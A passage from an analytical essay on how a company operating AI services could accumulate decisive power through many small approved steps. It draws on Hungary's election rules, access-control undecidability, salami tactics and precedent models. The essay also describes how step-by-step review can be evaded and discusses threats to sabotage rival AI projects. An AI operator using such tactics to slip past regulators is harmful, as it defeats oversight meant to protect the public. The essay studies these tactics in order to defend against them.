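The simplest mistake is to measure a service in isolation. In the five-service example, the company could stop 81 percent of forbidden training runs with monitoring and disconnection together, but none with either alone. If the safety regulator assessed monitoring alone and the telecommunications regulator assessed disconnection alone, each would find an effect of zero, and so would the sum of their assessments. If the telecommunications regulator instead measured what disconnection adds to the monitoring already in place, it would find an increase of 81 percentage points. When both services are measured this way, the increase is attributed to whichever is approved second, so it is counted in either order.

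Correct measurement also takes less work than Lindblom feared. A body that reviews 20 services in the order they apply needs only 20 assessments, each comparing one new service with one existing package. It does not have to study every possible combination of two or more services, which no agency could do because there are more than a million.

A body can measure every step correctly and still never add them up. Suppose it refuses any step that raises the operator's chance by 5 points or more. The largest of the 20 steps adds 4.8, so it refuses none of them. With a limit of 4 points, it would refuse the fourth step, which adds 4.2, but the operator could apply for the same extension in two halves that add about 2 points each. The operator can get past any fixed limit on the size of a step by dividing its steps into smaller ones. If the body instead capped the operator's total chance at 40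 percent, the operator would reach the cap during the sixth step, however finely it divided the steps.

Even a ceiling fails when several bodies each apply it only to their own approvals. Suppose the ceiling is 40 percent and five bodies grant four steps each. Each body keeps an accurate record of its own approvals but doesn't know about the others'. Each calculates that the operator's chance of gaining decisive power has risen from 20 to 35 percent, when the twenty steps together have raised it to 92 percent. All five may do an excellent job of protecting the interests they are responsible for, such as public health or a reliable telephone network, but none is responsible for the balance of power.

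Better information won't help if the approving body receives the benefit and others bear most of the risk, as with the traveler in Ithaca. Suppose an operator's takeover would cause a loss of 1,000 units of welfare, shared equally among ten countries. Each country considers approving one step, which is worth 10 units to that country alone and adds 4 percentage points to the operator's chance of taking over. The added risk creates an expected loss of 40 units, but only 4 of those fall on the approving country, so it expects to gain 6. Once all ten countries have approved their steps, each has received 10 units of benefit and bears 40 units of expected loss. Each is therefore 30 units worse off in expectation than if none had approved, even though each approval was in the interest of the country that gave it.

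### Hungary and the Frankenstate

In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of law and politics, described a "Frankenstate" as a state "composed from various perfectly reasonable pieces" that cause harm in combination. Reviewers using a checklist of good governance can tick every box and still miss the problem, because they check each piece but not how the pieces interact. Her example was Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose party, Fidesz, won enough seats in 2010 to change the constitution.

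Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* traces how the Hungarian government assembled its election law. The government cut the number of seats in parliament roughly in half, which required redrawing every district, and the new districts varied in size by up to 25 percent. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommends no more than 10 percent. But Germany permits 25 percent, so the Hungarian government could ask what was wrong with a German rule. Scheppele calls such borrowings "worst practices". Each is accepted in some respectable democracy, so anyone who criticizes it elsewhere risks being accused of a double standard.

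Uneven districts do little harm in Germany because around half of the members of its parliament come from party lists, and Germany allocates those seats to bring each party's total into line with its votes. Hungary doesn't use its list seats this way. It also adopted winner compensation, a rule from Italy. In Hungary's version, any votes a winning district candidate didn't need count toward the party's list. If a candidate beats the runner-up by 20,000 votes to 12,000, the party gets 7,999 extra list votes. Scheppele considers the resulting system one of the most disproportionate in Europe.

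A simplified example shows how two electoral changes can interact. Suppose a parliament has 100 district seats and 100 list seats, and changing the constitution takes 134 of the 200 votes. A party with 45 percent of the vote wins 80 districts against a divided opposition, along with 45 list seats. Uneven districts would give it six more district seats, and winner compensation would give it five more list seats.

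| Rules | District seats | List seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists correct the total, equal districts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Lists correct the total, uneven districts | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| No correction, equal districts | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No correction, uneven districts | 86 | 45 | 131 |
| No correction, winner compensation | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| No correction, both | 86 | 50 | 136 |

Uneven districts gain the party nothing if the German correction is in place. Without that correction, uneven districts and winner compensation together give the party control of the constitution, though neither does so alone. A reviewer who compared Hungary's district rule with Germany's would find that they match exactly, but would not learn what the rule does in Hungary.

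The actual results are consistent with this. In 2010, under the old law, Fidesz and its small ally won 53 percent of the list vote and 68 percent of the seats. In 2014, the first election under the new law, their vote fell to 45 percent, but they won 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. They won 133 seats again in 2018 with 49 percent of the vote, and 135 in 2022 with 54 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of the borrowed rules, because single-member districts favor the largest party in any country, and in 2014 Fidesz also faced a split opposition.

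In Hungary, unlike in the five-service example, a single majority wrote all the rules and presumably understood how they would fit together. The people who missed the combination, or found it hard to object to, were outsiders comparing one rule at a time. The case is therefore good evidence that reviewers who check one item at a time can overlook a designed combination, but weaker evidence about whether such a combination would arise by accident.

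Orbán lost the 2026 election. His package of rules had made victory easier but not certain, so it fell short of decisive power. Winner compensation also rewards whichever party wins the districts, even one that its designers oppose. But the rules stayed in place after his defeat. *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, a post-election interview by the European Center for Populism Studies, lists the priorities as reforming the Constitutional Court, restoring judicial checks and changing the election law. The title of another interview, Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), reflects her pessimism. Lindblom's hope that officials can correct a bad step looks weaker when the steps have changed the courts and the voting system, which are the usual means of correction.

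### What nobody can foresee in general

A body that sees the whole package and adds it up correctly knows how much power the operator has today, but not necessarily what the operator could obtain later under rules already in force. Computer scientists ran into this problem when many users began to share the same machines. They had to ask whether a chain of permitted actions could eventually give a stranger access to a file once one user had shared it with another.

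*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read or own it. Subjects are also objects, since one program may have rights over another.

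A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a short series of operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. In one example, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so becomes their owner. As owner, Sam can use further commands to let another process, Joe, run Code and read Data.

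Harrison and colleagues call a starting table *safe* for a given right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. An owner can always give access away, so the test is useful only after removing the subjects whom everyone trusts not to do so. It then covers the worst that the remaining, untrusted subjects could do. They proved that no general procedure can determine, for every table and every list of commands, whether the table is safe.

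The proof relies on the Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer that reads a tape one cell at a time, with one symbol in each cell. The machine follows a fixed list of rules for what to write in the cell, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no single procedure can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

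Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

1. **The tape.** Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. **The symbols.** If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject holds a right called X over itself.
3. **The position and state.** If the machine is in state q and is reading the second cell, the second subject also holds a right called q over itself.
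4. **The moves.** Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Suppose the rule is to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The command checks that the second subject holds q and X, removes both, gives it Y, and gives p to the first subject.
5. **More tape.** When the machine runs past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

The right named after the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. Anyone with a general test for safety could therefore use it to predict whether any Turing machine would reach its final state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also showed that for some individual systems, each with one fixed list of commands, no procedure gives the right answer for every starting table.

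In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, though neither overturns the main theorem. They also extended the result to the question people usually care about, proving that no general procedure can determine whether a particular subject can ever obtain a particular right over a particular object.

A procedure can check every system in which each command performs only one operation. In such a system, no command can both create a subject and give it a right, so the commands can't build an endless tape. The original proof wrongly ignored commands that remove rights, but Tripunitara and Li repaired it without changing the conclusion. Harrison and colleagues thought such restricted systems too limited to be of much practical interest.

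Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that safety remains undecidable even when no one can remove rights, so permissions that only accumulate are no easier to predict. Some other restrictions do help. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 whose safety a procedure can check in time proportional to the system's size.

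The comparison with institutions is fairly direct. Operators correspond to subjects, computing sites and networks to objects, and legal permissions to rights. The commands are rules that let an operator with some permissions get others. For example, a law might let any operator that monitors a site disconnect it in an emergency, or let a company transfer its permissions to a new subsidiary. Subsidiaries matter because a company can keep creating them, as the imitation Turing machine keeps creating subjects.

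In the model, however, anyone who meets a command's conditions can carry it out, while a regulator can refuse an application that meets every condition. The theorem therefore applies best to permissions that take effect without a new decision, through standing emergency powers, automatic data sharing or contracts that pass to a new owner. The theorem is also no excuse for an agency to ignore the package in front of it. Harrison and colleagues point out that it is easy to check whether a single command would immediately grant a given right. The hard part is foreseeing every sequence of commands that might follow.

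Real institutions are also finite. If nobody can create new subjects or objects, a procedure can always determine whether a table is safe, although the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Five operators with five possible permissions each give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million, which a computer can search quickly. Twenty operators with twenty possible permissions each give 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. An agency might still find a shortcut for its own rules, since the theorem rules out only a method that works for every set of rules.

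Even a successful check would cover only the rights the agency thought to ask about. Decisive power depends on what everyone else can do, so no one can enter it in a cell as a right. The model also assumes a fixed list of commands, but a legislature can add new ones at any time. A proof that an operator could never obtain a permission would therefore hold only until the law changed.

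## Salami tactics and faits accomplis

An operator that understands step review can choose steps that are likely to pass it. The Hungarian government partly did this by borrowing respectable rules one at a time. Scholars of international politics have studied the method mainly in territorial disputes, where an aggressor takes a little land, waits to see what happens and then takes a little more. Their work includes a formal model of the method and data covering a century.

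A *fait accompli* is a change that one side makes without its rival's prior consent, leaving the rival to accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. *Salami tactics* are repeated, limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke serious retaliation.

### From Rákosi to Schelling

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War. Rákosi said he had beaten his rivals by inciting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." The Communists couldn't outvote the Smallholders Party, which had won a majority in the 1945 election, so they pressed it to expel the members they objected to most. Its leaders gave up some colleagues in the hope of keeping the rest.

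The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Either superpower could push into the other's sphere "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then increase the intrusion by imperceptible degrees. The tactic works because a government that promises to fight for a city has promised nothing definite about one checkpoint, and few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over one. Schelling added that an intruder who meets resistance can back out without embarrassment by pretending that the trespass was a mistake or that someone acted without orders.

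Rákosi's victims agreed to each slice under pressure, whereas Schelling's intruder acts without asking permission. Maass, a political scientist at Old Dominion University, builds on Schelling's version, arguing that salami tactics require a lasting rivalry and a limited fait accompli, with the prospect of more to come. A fait accompli alone isn't enough. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956, an example given by the military strategy magazine War on the Rocks, was a fait accompli but was neither gradual nor coercive.

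A successful fait accompli also forces the side that was defending the old arrangement to start a confrontation if it wants that arrangement back, with the risk and blame that this involves.

### When accepting beats retaliating

Maass models the tactic as two decisions. First, a state decides whether to act. If it does, it pays a cost *c*, gains influence *i* and expects further gains *x*ₛ later. Its rival then decides whether to accept the change or retaliate. Accepting means losing *i* and also *x*ᵣ, the future losses that the rival expects to follow. Retaliating costs the rival *r*, inflicts a punishment *u* on the state and has a probability *v* of reversing the change, which would save the rival both *i* and *x*ᵣ. Measured from the status quo, the rival's payoffs are:

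- accept: −i − xᵣ
- retaliate: −r − (1 − v)(i + xᵣ)

Accepting is therefore better whenever:

r > v(i + xᵣ)

In words, the rival gives in when retaliation costs more than it can expect to save. If *p* is the probability that the rival accepts, the state should act when:

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + xₛ) > c + (1 − p)u

The left side is everything the state hopes to gain, multiplied by its chance of keeping it. The right side is what the state gives up by acting, plus the punishment multiplied by its likelihood.

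Suppose a state wants five islands, each worth 10, and plans to take them one at a time. Each seizure uses resources worth 2. Retaliating would use resources worth 9 and give its rival a 40 percent chance of recovering the latest island and ending the campaign. The rival thinks the first seizure is probably a one-off and expects to lose only 5 more. If it accepts the seizure, it expects to lose 15 in total. If it retaliates, it loses 9 and still expects to lose 60 percent of the 15, for a total of 18, so it accepts.

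A rival that knew the plan would retaliate, because it would lose 50 by accepting and only 39 by retaliating (9 plus 60 percent of 50). The table covers both rivals over the whole campaign.

| Island taken | Value still at stake | Expected saving from retaliation | Rival that knows the plan | Rival that always expects to lose 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 20 | Retaliates | Accepts |
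| Second | 40 | 16 | Retaliates | Accepts |
| Third | 30 | 12 | Retaliates | Accepts |
| Fourth | 20 | 8 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fifth | 10 | 4 | Accepts | Accepts |

The well-informed rival has the most reason to resist at the first island, when all five islands are still at stake. If it discovers the plan only after losing three, it will rationally let the last two go as well, because they are worth less than the 9 it would lose by resisting.

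Even if retaliation is certain, it may not deter the state. If the punishment is 6, the state expects to keep 30 (60 percent of 50) and lose 8 in total. To deter it, the rival would have to raise the punishment above 28 or the chance of reversal above 84 percent.

Maass concludes that five circumstances favor the tactic:

1. Retaliation would cost the rival a lot (high *r*).
2. The rival would probably fail to reverse the change (low *v*).
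3. The fait accompli is cheap to carry out (low *c*).
4. The rival has little fear of further losses (low *x*ᵣ).
5. The state itself expects further gains (high *x*ₛ).

He combines the two conditions into a single inequality, r > v(c + xᵣ − xₛ), which contains all five quantities. It is useful as a summary but not as a test, because the original two conditions both have to hold. In the island example, the rival that knows the plan satisfies the inequality easily, since 9 is greater than 0.4 × (2 + 40 − 40), or 0.8, yet that rival retaliates.

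The fourth and fifth circumstances are also in tension. A state with large ambitions has more to gain from the tactic, but each slice gives its rival more evidence of those ambitions, so it has to work to keep the rival's fears low. It can do this by claiming a limited aim, appealing to a principle that other countries accept, or blaming somebody else.

### How often it works

According to Maass, the political scientist Dan Altman found in a 2017 article that since the First World War states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by coercive threat, meaning a demand that makes the owner hand the land over. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*, reports that his latest data set covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy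 a large area, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war.

In *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, US Army officer Colas (2022) uses Altman's figures to count 65 limited land grabs after 1945, but only four attempts by one state to absorb another completely by force. North Vietnam succeeded in absorbing South Vietnam, and Iraq failed to absorb Kuwait.

The nine-to-one ratio compares gains, so it doesn't mean that a fait accompli is nine times as likely to succeed as a threat. States may make fewer threats, or get what they want through threats that leave no public record. The tactic is also dangerous. The Dickey Center reports Altman's finding that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Colas says that a vigorous military response while the seizure is under way is often enough to defeat it.

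The gains have usually been modest, too. According to another article in War on the Rocks, most of Altman's cases involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. Since 1990, most faits accomplis have targeted territory without a garrison. Colas notes that this may be because troops deter a seizure, since attacking them could lead to escalation, or because states station troops only on land they would fight for anyway.

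### Florida, 1810 to 1819

Maass's main example is how the United States acquired Florida from Spain through a series of small seizures. American farm exports traveled down rivers that reached the sea through Spanish territory, so Thomas Jefferson wanted New Orleans and Florida. He got New Orleans, but not Florida, in the Louisiana Purchase.

In 1810, President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell the people of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that he was annexing the district. In March 1812, another agent, George Mathews, led 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves Patriots, into East Florida, where they seized the town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews, but he told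 the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back to Spain. American forces took Mobile in April 1813 without a fight.

Foreign adventurers occupied Amelia Island, in Spanish Florida, in 1817. President James Monroe sent troops to remove them and used the disorder to argue that Spain no longer governed the area. The following spring, General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with over 1,000 men to fight the Seminoles and took every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. Monroe stopped him from taking St. Augustine and blamed him for exceeding his orders. John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, warned the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that Spain might soon have no Florida left to give. Spain ceded the territory by treaty in 1819 in return for a fixed boundary farther west and a U.S. agreement to pay up to $5 million of private claims against Spain.

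All five circumstances were present. War would have been ruinous for Spain, which was already losing its American empire to rebels, and in October 1818 the European powers agreed to refuse it military aid. Spain had only a few poorly defended forts, so it couldn't easily undo the seizures. The United States spent little, because one agent and some local rebels were often enough. Madison and Monroe calmed Spanish fears by disavowing their own agents, citing self-defense and offering a firm boundary. They also expected more territory. Madison had told his agents to move on from West to East Florida, and six years after the United States renounced any claim to Texas in the treaty, Adams instructed an envoy to ask Mexico about moving the border.

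Spain's leaders recognized the pattern, called American conduct "Machiavellian" and resisted for years. But recognizing it did them little good, because when *v* is close to zero, v(i + xᵣ) is small however much the rival fears for the future. They formally consented to the loss of the whole territory only at the end, when they had almost nothing left to refuse.

Maass chose Florida and his other case because they fit the model closely. They illustrate the tactic well, but testing the model would also require cases in which states tried the tactic and failed, or could have used it and didn't.

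### Georgia, Crimea and the invasion of 2022

Maass's other case is Russia. In 2008 it detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war, after years of giving Russian passports to people who lived there. In February 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms took over Crimea's parliament, airports and military bases, and Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defense groups. Colas counts Ukraine's losses as 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. The United States quickly ruled out a military response both times, but it imposed sanctions over Crimea. Russia's prime minister estimated that the sanctions had cost Russia more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Maass thinks Putin expected sanctions and went ahead anyway, like the state in the island example that profits even though retaliation is certain.

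In February 2022, Russia moved from taking small slices of Ukraine to a full-scale invasion. Ukraine fought back, and Western governments supplied weapons on a scale they had avoided in 2014. Cecire (2026), in *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine*, judges Russia's demands "structurally unachievable" after almost five years of war. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* compares the invasion with the seizures that Maass studied and suggests that thin slices can last longer than large conquests. This fits the model, in which a rival facing a larger loss has more reason to retaliate.

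The invasion also suggests that salami tactics are limited because some aims are hard to divide. Russia could take Crimea in one slice and part of the Donbas in another, but it couldn't take control of the Ukrainian government that way.

Small slices may be a sign that deterrence is partly working. An article in E-International Relations compares Russia's treatment of Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine. When Estonia, a NATO member, removed a Soviet-era statue, Russia responded with cyberattacks that Estonian law enforcement could handle. Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, lost territory. On this reading, an aggressor takes smaller slices where it fears war more.

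### Security services under the same five circumstances

Four of the five circumstances apply fairly well to the company in the five-service example.

A government that retaliates by canceling the company's software patching makes its own hospitals and banks easier to hack, so it suffers much of the harm even if the company does nothing in response. An aggressor usually loses something by carrying out a fait accompli, but customers pay this company to take each step, so *c* may well be negative. The company can also calm fears more convincingly than Madison could, because each service really is defensive and the company has nothing to disavow. It can also expect further gains, because monitoring makes permission to disconnect computers more valuable.

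The comparison is weakest on reversal. Spain would have needed an army to retake Baton Rouge, but a regulator can withdraw a license with a signature. That keeps *v* high at first, but it stays high only if the regulator can manage without the service and the company will comply, and a company close to decisive power might refuse.

The model also needs a change before it can describe services at all. Maass treats influence as zero-sum, so whatever the state gains, the rival loses. A security service benefits the people it protects, including some who have reason to worry about its operator. Let *b* be the benefit that such a rival would lose if it reversed the step. It then accepts when:

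r > v(i + xᵣ − b)

In the first island example, with *i* at 10, *v* at 40 percent and expected future losses of 5, adding a benefit of 12 leaves the rival with a net 3 at stake. It can expect to save only 1.2 by retaliating, so it accepts even if the cost of retaliation is very low. A rival that foresaw future losses of 40 would still have 38 at stake and could expect to save 15.2, well above the cost of 9. The benefit makes each step easier to accept but doesn't make the whole series safe.

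All of this assumes that the company wants the power it is accumulating, though it needn't have a master plan. Putin seems to have decided to take Crimea only after protests drove out the Ukrainian president he had supported, and Maass counts this kind of opportunism as salami tactics. A package of deployments can also grow without anyone wanting it to, in which case the incentives are different.

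### Approved at home, imposed abroad

The main difference from Florida is that the company asks first. A fait accompli is by definition done without the rival's consent, but in the example five legitimate bodies each consented to a service. The telecommunications regulator signed the permit itself, so it can't complain of a fait accompli. As far as those bodies are concerned, the company isn't using salami tactics. Its approach is closer to Rákosi's version of them than to Schelling's, but without the intimidation.

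But a body can consent only on behalf of those it represents. Territorial faits accomplis usually have approval at home too. When China builds on a disputed reef in the South China Sea, its government has approved the construction, but its neighbors have not agreed to it. Similarly, if a laboratory outside the alliance rents computers in an allied country, the regulator there can approve the disconnection service and so allow the company to shut down the laboratory's work. Neither the laboratory nor its government has any say in that approval. The defense ministry's approval of drones also changes the military position of every neighboring state without those states' consent.

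Something similar can happen within the alliance. The health ministry may learn of the drones from the newspapers, and citizens may learn of all five services the same way. They have remedies that a foreign government lacks, including courts and elections, so calling the approvals a fait accompli stretches the term. Still, they face the same unattractive choice between accepting a service that many people already rely on and starting a fight to remove it. Lawful approval makes that fight harder to win. Jackson's invasion was easy to recognize as an invasion, but a state that objects to an approved security service has to explain why it opposes protecting hospitals.

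### Whether rivals would react in time

The record of territorial conquest partly supports Drexler's expectation of preemptive opposition. Attempts to absorb whole countries have become rare, and Russia's attempt in 2022 met the strong resistance he would predict.

His expectation holds up less well for small seizures. Altman states in his 2018 slides for NSI, a defense research firm, that credible deterrence against brute-force attack doesn't imply credible deterrence against faits accomplis. In Florida, Georgia and Crimea, the rivals recognized what was happening, but the aggressor kept what it had taken. Opposition often came, but only after the seizure, when it had to be strong enough to reverse what had happened.

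A defender of Drexler could reply that no one has ever gained decisive power over the whole world by taking islands. States tolerate small losses because they are small, and they might watch much more closely if those losses could eventually give someone control over everyone. This is a fair reply, and the territorial data can't settle it. But somebody would have to recognize the danger while the steps still looked minor, and the island example suggests they would have to do so early.

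### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of organized opposition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because both would perish. A state that saw a rival pulling ahead could start with espionage and covert interference in the rival's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centers.

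One objection is that AI progress is gradual, so there is no clear line to enforce. If each new system is only slightly better than the last, no single one is worth the risk of bombing a data center. This is the same problem as in Schelling's checkpoint example. In Maass's terms, *i* is small at each step and *r* includes the danger of war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states draw the line at intelligence recursion, meaning AI systems that carry out AI research fully autonomously rather than helping human researchers. According to the paper, this could speed up progress so much that the leading state would become unbeatable. States could then threaten to sabotage a particular kind of project, which is easier to communicate than a general warning against getting too far ahead. It also helps that states have a range of responses. Covert interference costs far less than an air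 strike, which lowers *r*, and Maass likewise advises defenders to prepare cheaper forms of retaliation than war.

This reply is only partly convincing. The share of research that AI systems do without human help can itself rise a few percentage points at a time, and a government that wants to stay below the line can keep some humans nominally in charge. Altman is skeptical of relying on announced lines in general. In his slides for NSI, he calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as the small Allied force in West Berlin, which an attacker couldn't avoid hitting. He also warns that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli.

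The line also doesn't cover the accumulation in the five-service example, because the company could acquire all five permissions using AI systems that do no AI research. A rival that wanted to stop it by sabotage would have to attack services that protect hospitals and screen for pathogens, and would itself be breaking the law. Sabotage is also no use to a health ministry worried about a company its own government has licensed.

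### Deterrence through law

Threats of punishment generally work poorly against small steps, and in *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, Maass (2025) attributes this partly to international law. The law permits force in self-defense against an armed attack, which discourages invasions but also makes armed retaliation hard to justify against anything less, such as sabotage, election interference or a fishing fleet that crowds out a neighbor's boats. Strategists call this range of actions between peace and war the gray zone.

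Maass doesn't want to solve this by legalizing armed retaliation. Defenders hold back because they don't want a war, and legal permission wouldn't change that. Agreed sanctions have a related problem, since they hurt the countries that impose them and each has a reason to leave the job to others. He prefers deterrence by denial, which makes the aggressor expect to fail. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on somebody finding the nerve to retaliate later. He proposes three legal steps:

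1. **Define the offense.** International law would recognize "gray zone aggression", meaning a state's use of unarmed means against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence.
2. **Criminalize the methods.** States would agree on crimes such as sabotage and cyberattack, so that the people who carry them out risk arrest and become harder and more expensive to recruit.
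3. **Cooperate on enforcement.** Governments would share intelligence to establish who was responsible, and make extradition and joint policing routine.

He admits that China, Russia and Iran may not want to give up methods that serve them well, and that the United States has long used such methods too. He also warns that rules against propaganda could threaten legitimate political speech.

These laws would not apply to the five-service package. Its operator is a company that acts openly and holds a valid permit for everything it does, so there is no hidden culprit to identify and no crime to prosecute. The laws could apply if the company began using its access to interfere in another country on a government's behalf.

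The logic of denial applies beyond the laws. In the island example, raising the chance of reversal worked without increasing the punishment. For AI services, a country could keep a second supplier of software patches, or make sure it can restore a disconnected network without the operator's help. Either measure would limit what the operator gains from a permission, whatever the operator's intentions. But the country would have to pay for the measure before the first few steps looked dangerous, and Maass observes that salami tactics tend to target interests that defenders don't think are worth the investment.

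## How one approval makes the next harder to refuse

Salami tactics are a way of seeking power deliberately. Power can also build up without anyone seeking it, when many people make decisions that are sensible individually but together concentrate power in one place. Either process can be fast or slow. A leader can spend ten years dismantling a country's checks and balances according to a plan made at the start, and competition between companies could take most decisions out of human hands within months without anyone wanting that. Most real cases probably involve both deliberate and unplanned concentration of power.

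Even if the company in the five-service example has no plan to accumulate power, each regulator might find the next application harder to refuse than the last. Researchers have suggested that reviewers may get used to what they see, earlier approvals may be used to justify new ones, powers granted in emergencies may remain afterward, and institutions may lose the ability to manage without AI help. The evidence for these explanations is very uneven.

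### Getting used to small changes

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people who check others' work miss cheating that grows slowly. Their 76 participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that it was within 10 percent of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. One group saw honest estimates for ten rounds and then estimates of about $14 for six more. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point.

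Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group 24 percent. Money can't explain the gap, because both groups had the same incentives. Participants earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, but each approval had a 10 percent chance of being checked, and they lost $5 if the estimate was too far off. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, minus an expected penalty of 50 cents. In a second experiment, with 74 people, participants later estimated the jar's contents themselves. Those who had seen the gradual rise said $11.14 on average, against $10.23 for the others, so the gradual rise seemed to have changed how much they saw in the jar.

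This was the most direct evidence that reviewers tolerate gradual change, and it has not held up. In a February 2025 statement, Max Bazerman said he no longer stands by the paper. The statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who worked with Francesca Gino account for the data in their joint papers. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's four studies, which did not confirm the original result. He also reports that Gino helped collect the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, all later than this one. She denies wrongdoing.

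Studies of people's own dishonesty have had conflicting results on whether small steps encourage it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. But in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), four experiments found that people were more likely to commit serious bribery when the chance came all at once. In one version, described in the association's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, players competed for contracts. Some could gain full control of an official in two steps, by paying for a banquet and later a vacation, while others could buy it with a single bribe for the same total price. Players were much more likely to take the single bribe.

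An agency can drift because its rules compare each application with the last one it approved. This explanation doesn't require regulators to be psychologically blind to slow change, an idea that shouldn't be relied on much. In the penny estimates, each rise of 40 cents was about 4 percent of the previous round's estimate, well within a 10 percent tolerance, but measured against the true value, the estimate exceeded that tolerance in the fourth round.

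### When an earlier grant settles the next case

Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020), in *Executive Absolutism*, offer a formal model of how a president's authority grows through precedent. It has two players, a politician who always wants more authority and a court that can say no. Authority over some area of policy is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Each period runs as follows:

1. Both players see how severe current circumstances are. The number θ is high in a war or a deep slump and averages zero.
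2. The politician claims some level of authority.
3. The court upholds or overturns the claim. If it upholds the claim, everything up to that level is lawful forever. If it overturns the claim, authority stays at its previous level forever.

The court has a constitutional ideal, κ, for the politician's authority, but would like the politician to have more in bad times. If the politician ends the period with authority y, the court's payoff is −(y − κ − θ)², so the court is worse off when the politician has too little authority in a crisis or too much in quiet years.

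Howell and colleagues prove that even a court with a permanent veto can't stop a politician from accumulating authority. The harm from upholding a claim shrinks toward zero as the claim gets smaller, but the harm from refusing does not, because a refusal leaves the country unable to adapt in every future crisis. Even in the calmest year, then, the politician can find a claim small enough for the court to accept. Because the politician makes only such claims, the court never uses its veto, and the politician's authority eventually approaches 1.

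In a simplified version of the model, suppose the court's ideal level of authority is 0.3 and the politician already has that much. In 98 years out of 100 nothing unusual happens (θ is 0), one year brings an extreme crisis (θ is 12), and one brings an equally extreme swing the other way. The court values each year at 90 percent of the one before, and the politician always claims as much authority as the court will accept. Authority then rises to 0.39 after the first ordinary year, 0.43 after the second, 0.50 after the fifth and 0.56 after the tenth. A crisis in any of those years would raise it to 1 immediately.

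As a general result of the model, increases in authority get smaller over time. A politician who already has a lot of authority can handle most emergencies, so the court has less reason to grant more. A politician whom the court held back earlier can even overtake a rival who started ahead. In the published version, *Executive absolutism* (2023), Howell and colleagues point out that a small claim now leaves room for a larger one later. Precedent in this model prevents authority from falling, but it doesn't make the court more generous.

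The severity of a refusal also helps the politician, because it makes the court reluctant to refuse. Howell and colleagues compare refusal to "a big club behind the door." When they tried a milder rule, under which a refusal blocks only claims above the rejected level, the court still accepted some new claim in every period. Under that rule, however, they could show that authority reaches its maximum only if the politician is very patient or very impatient. They also added elections, so that an incumbent has to worry about how a successor will use new powers. This worry restrains the incumbent only if holding office is a strong enough handicap in the next election.

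Several assumptions carry the result:

- **Crises can be extreme.** It must be possible, however unlikely, for things to get so bad that the court would rather grant complete authority forever than do without it that day. If no crisis could be that bad, growth might stop partway.
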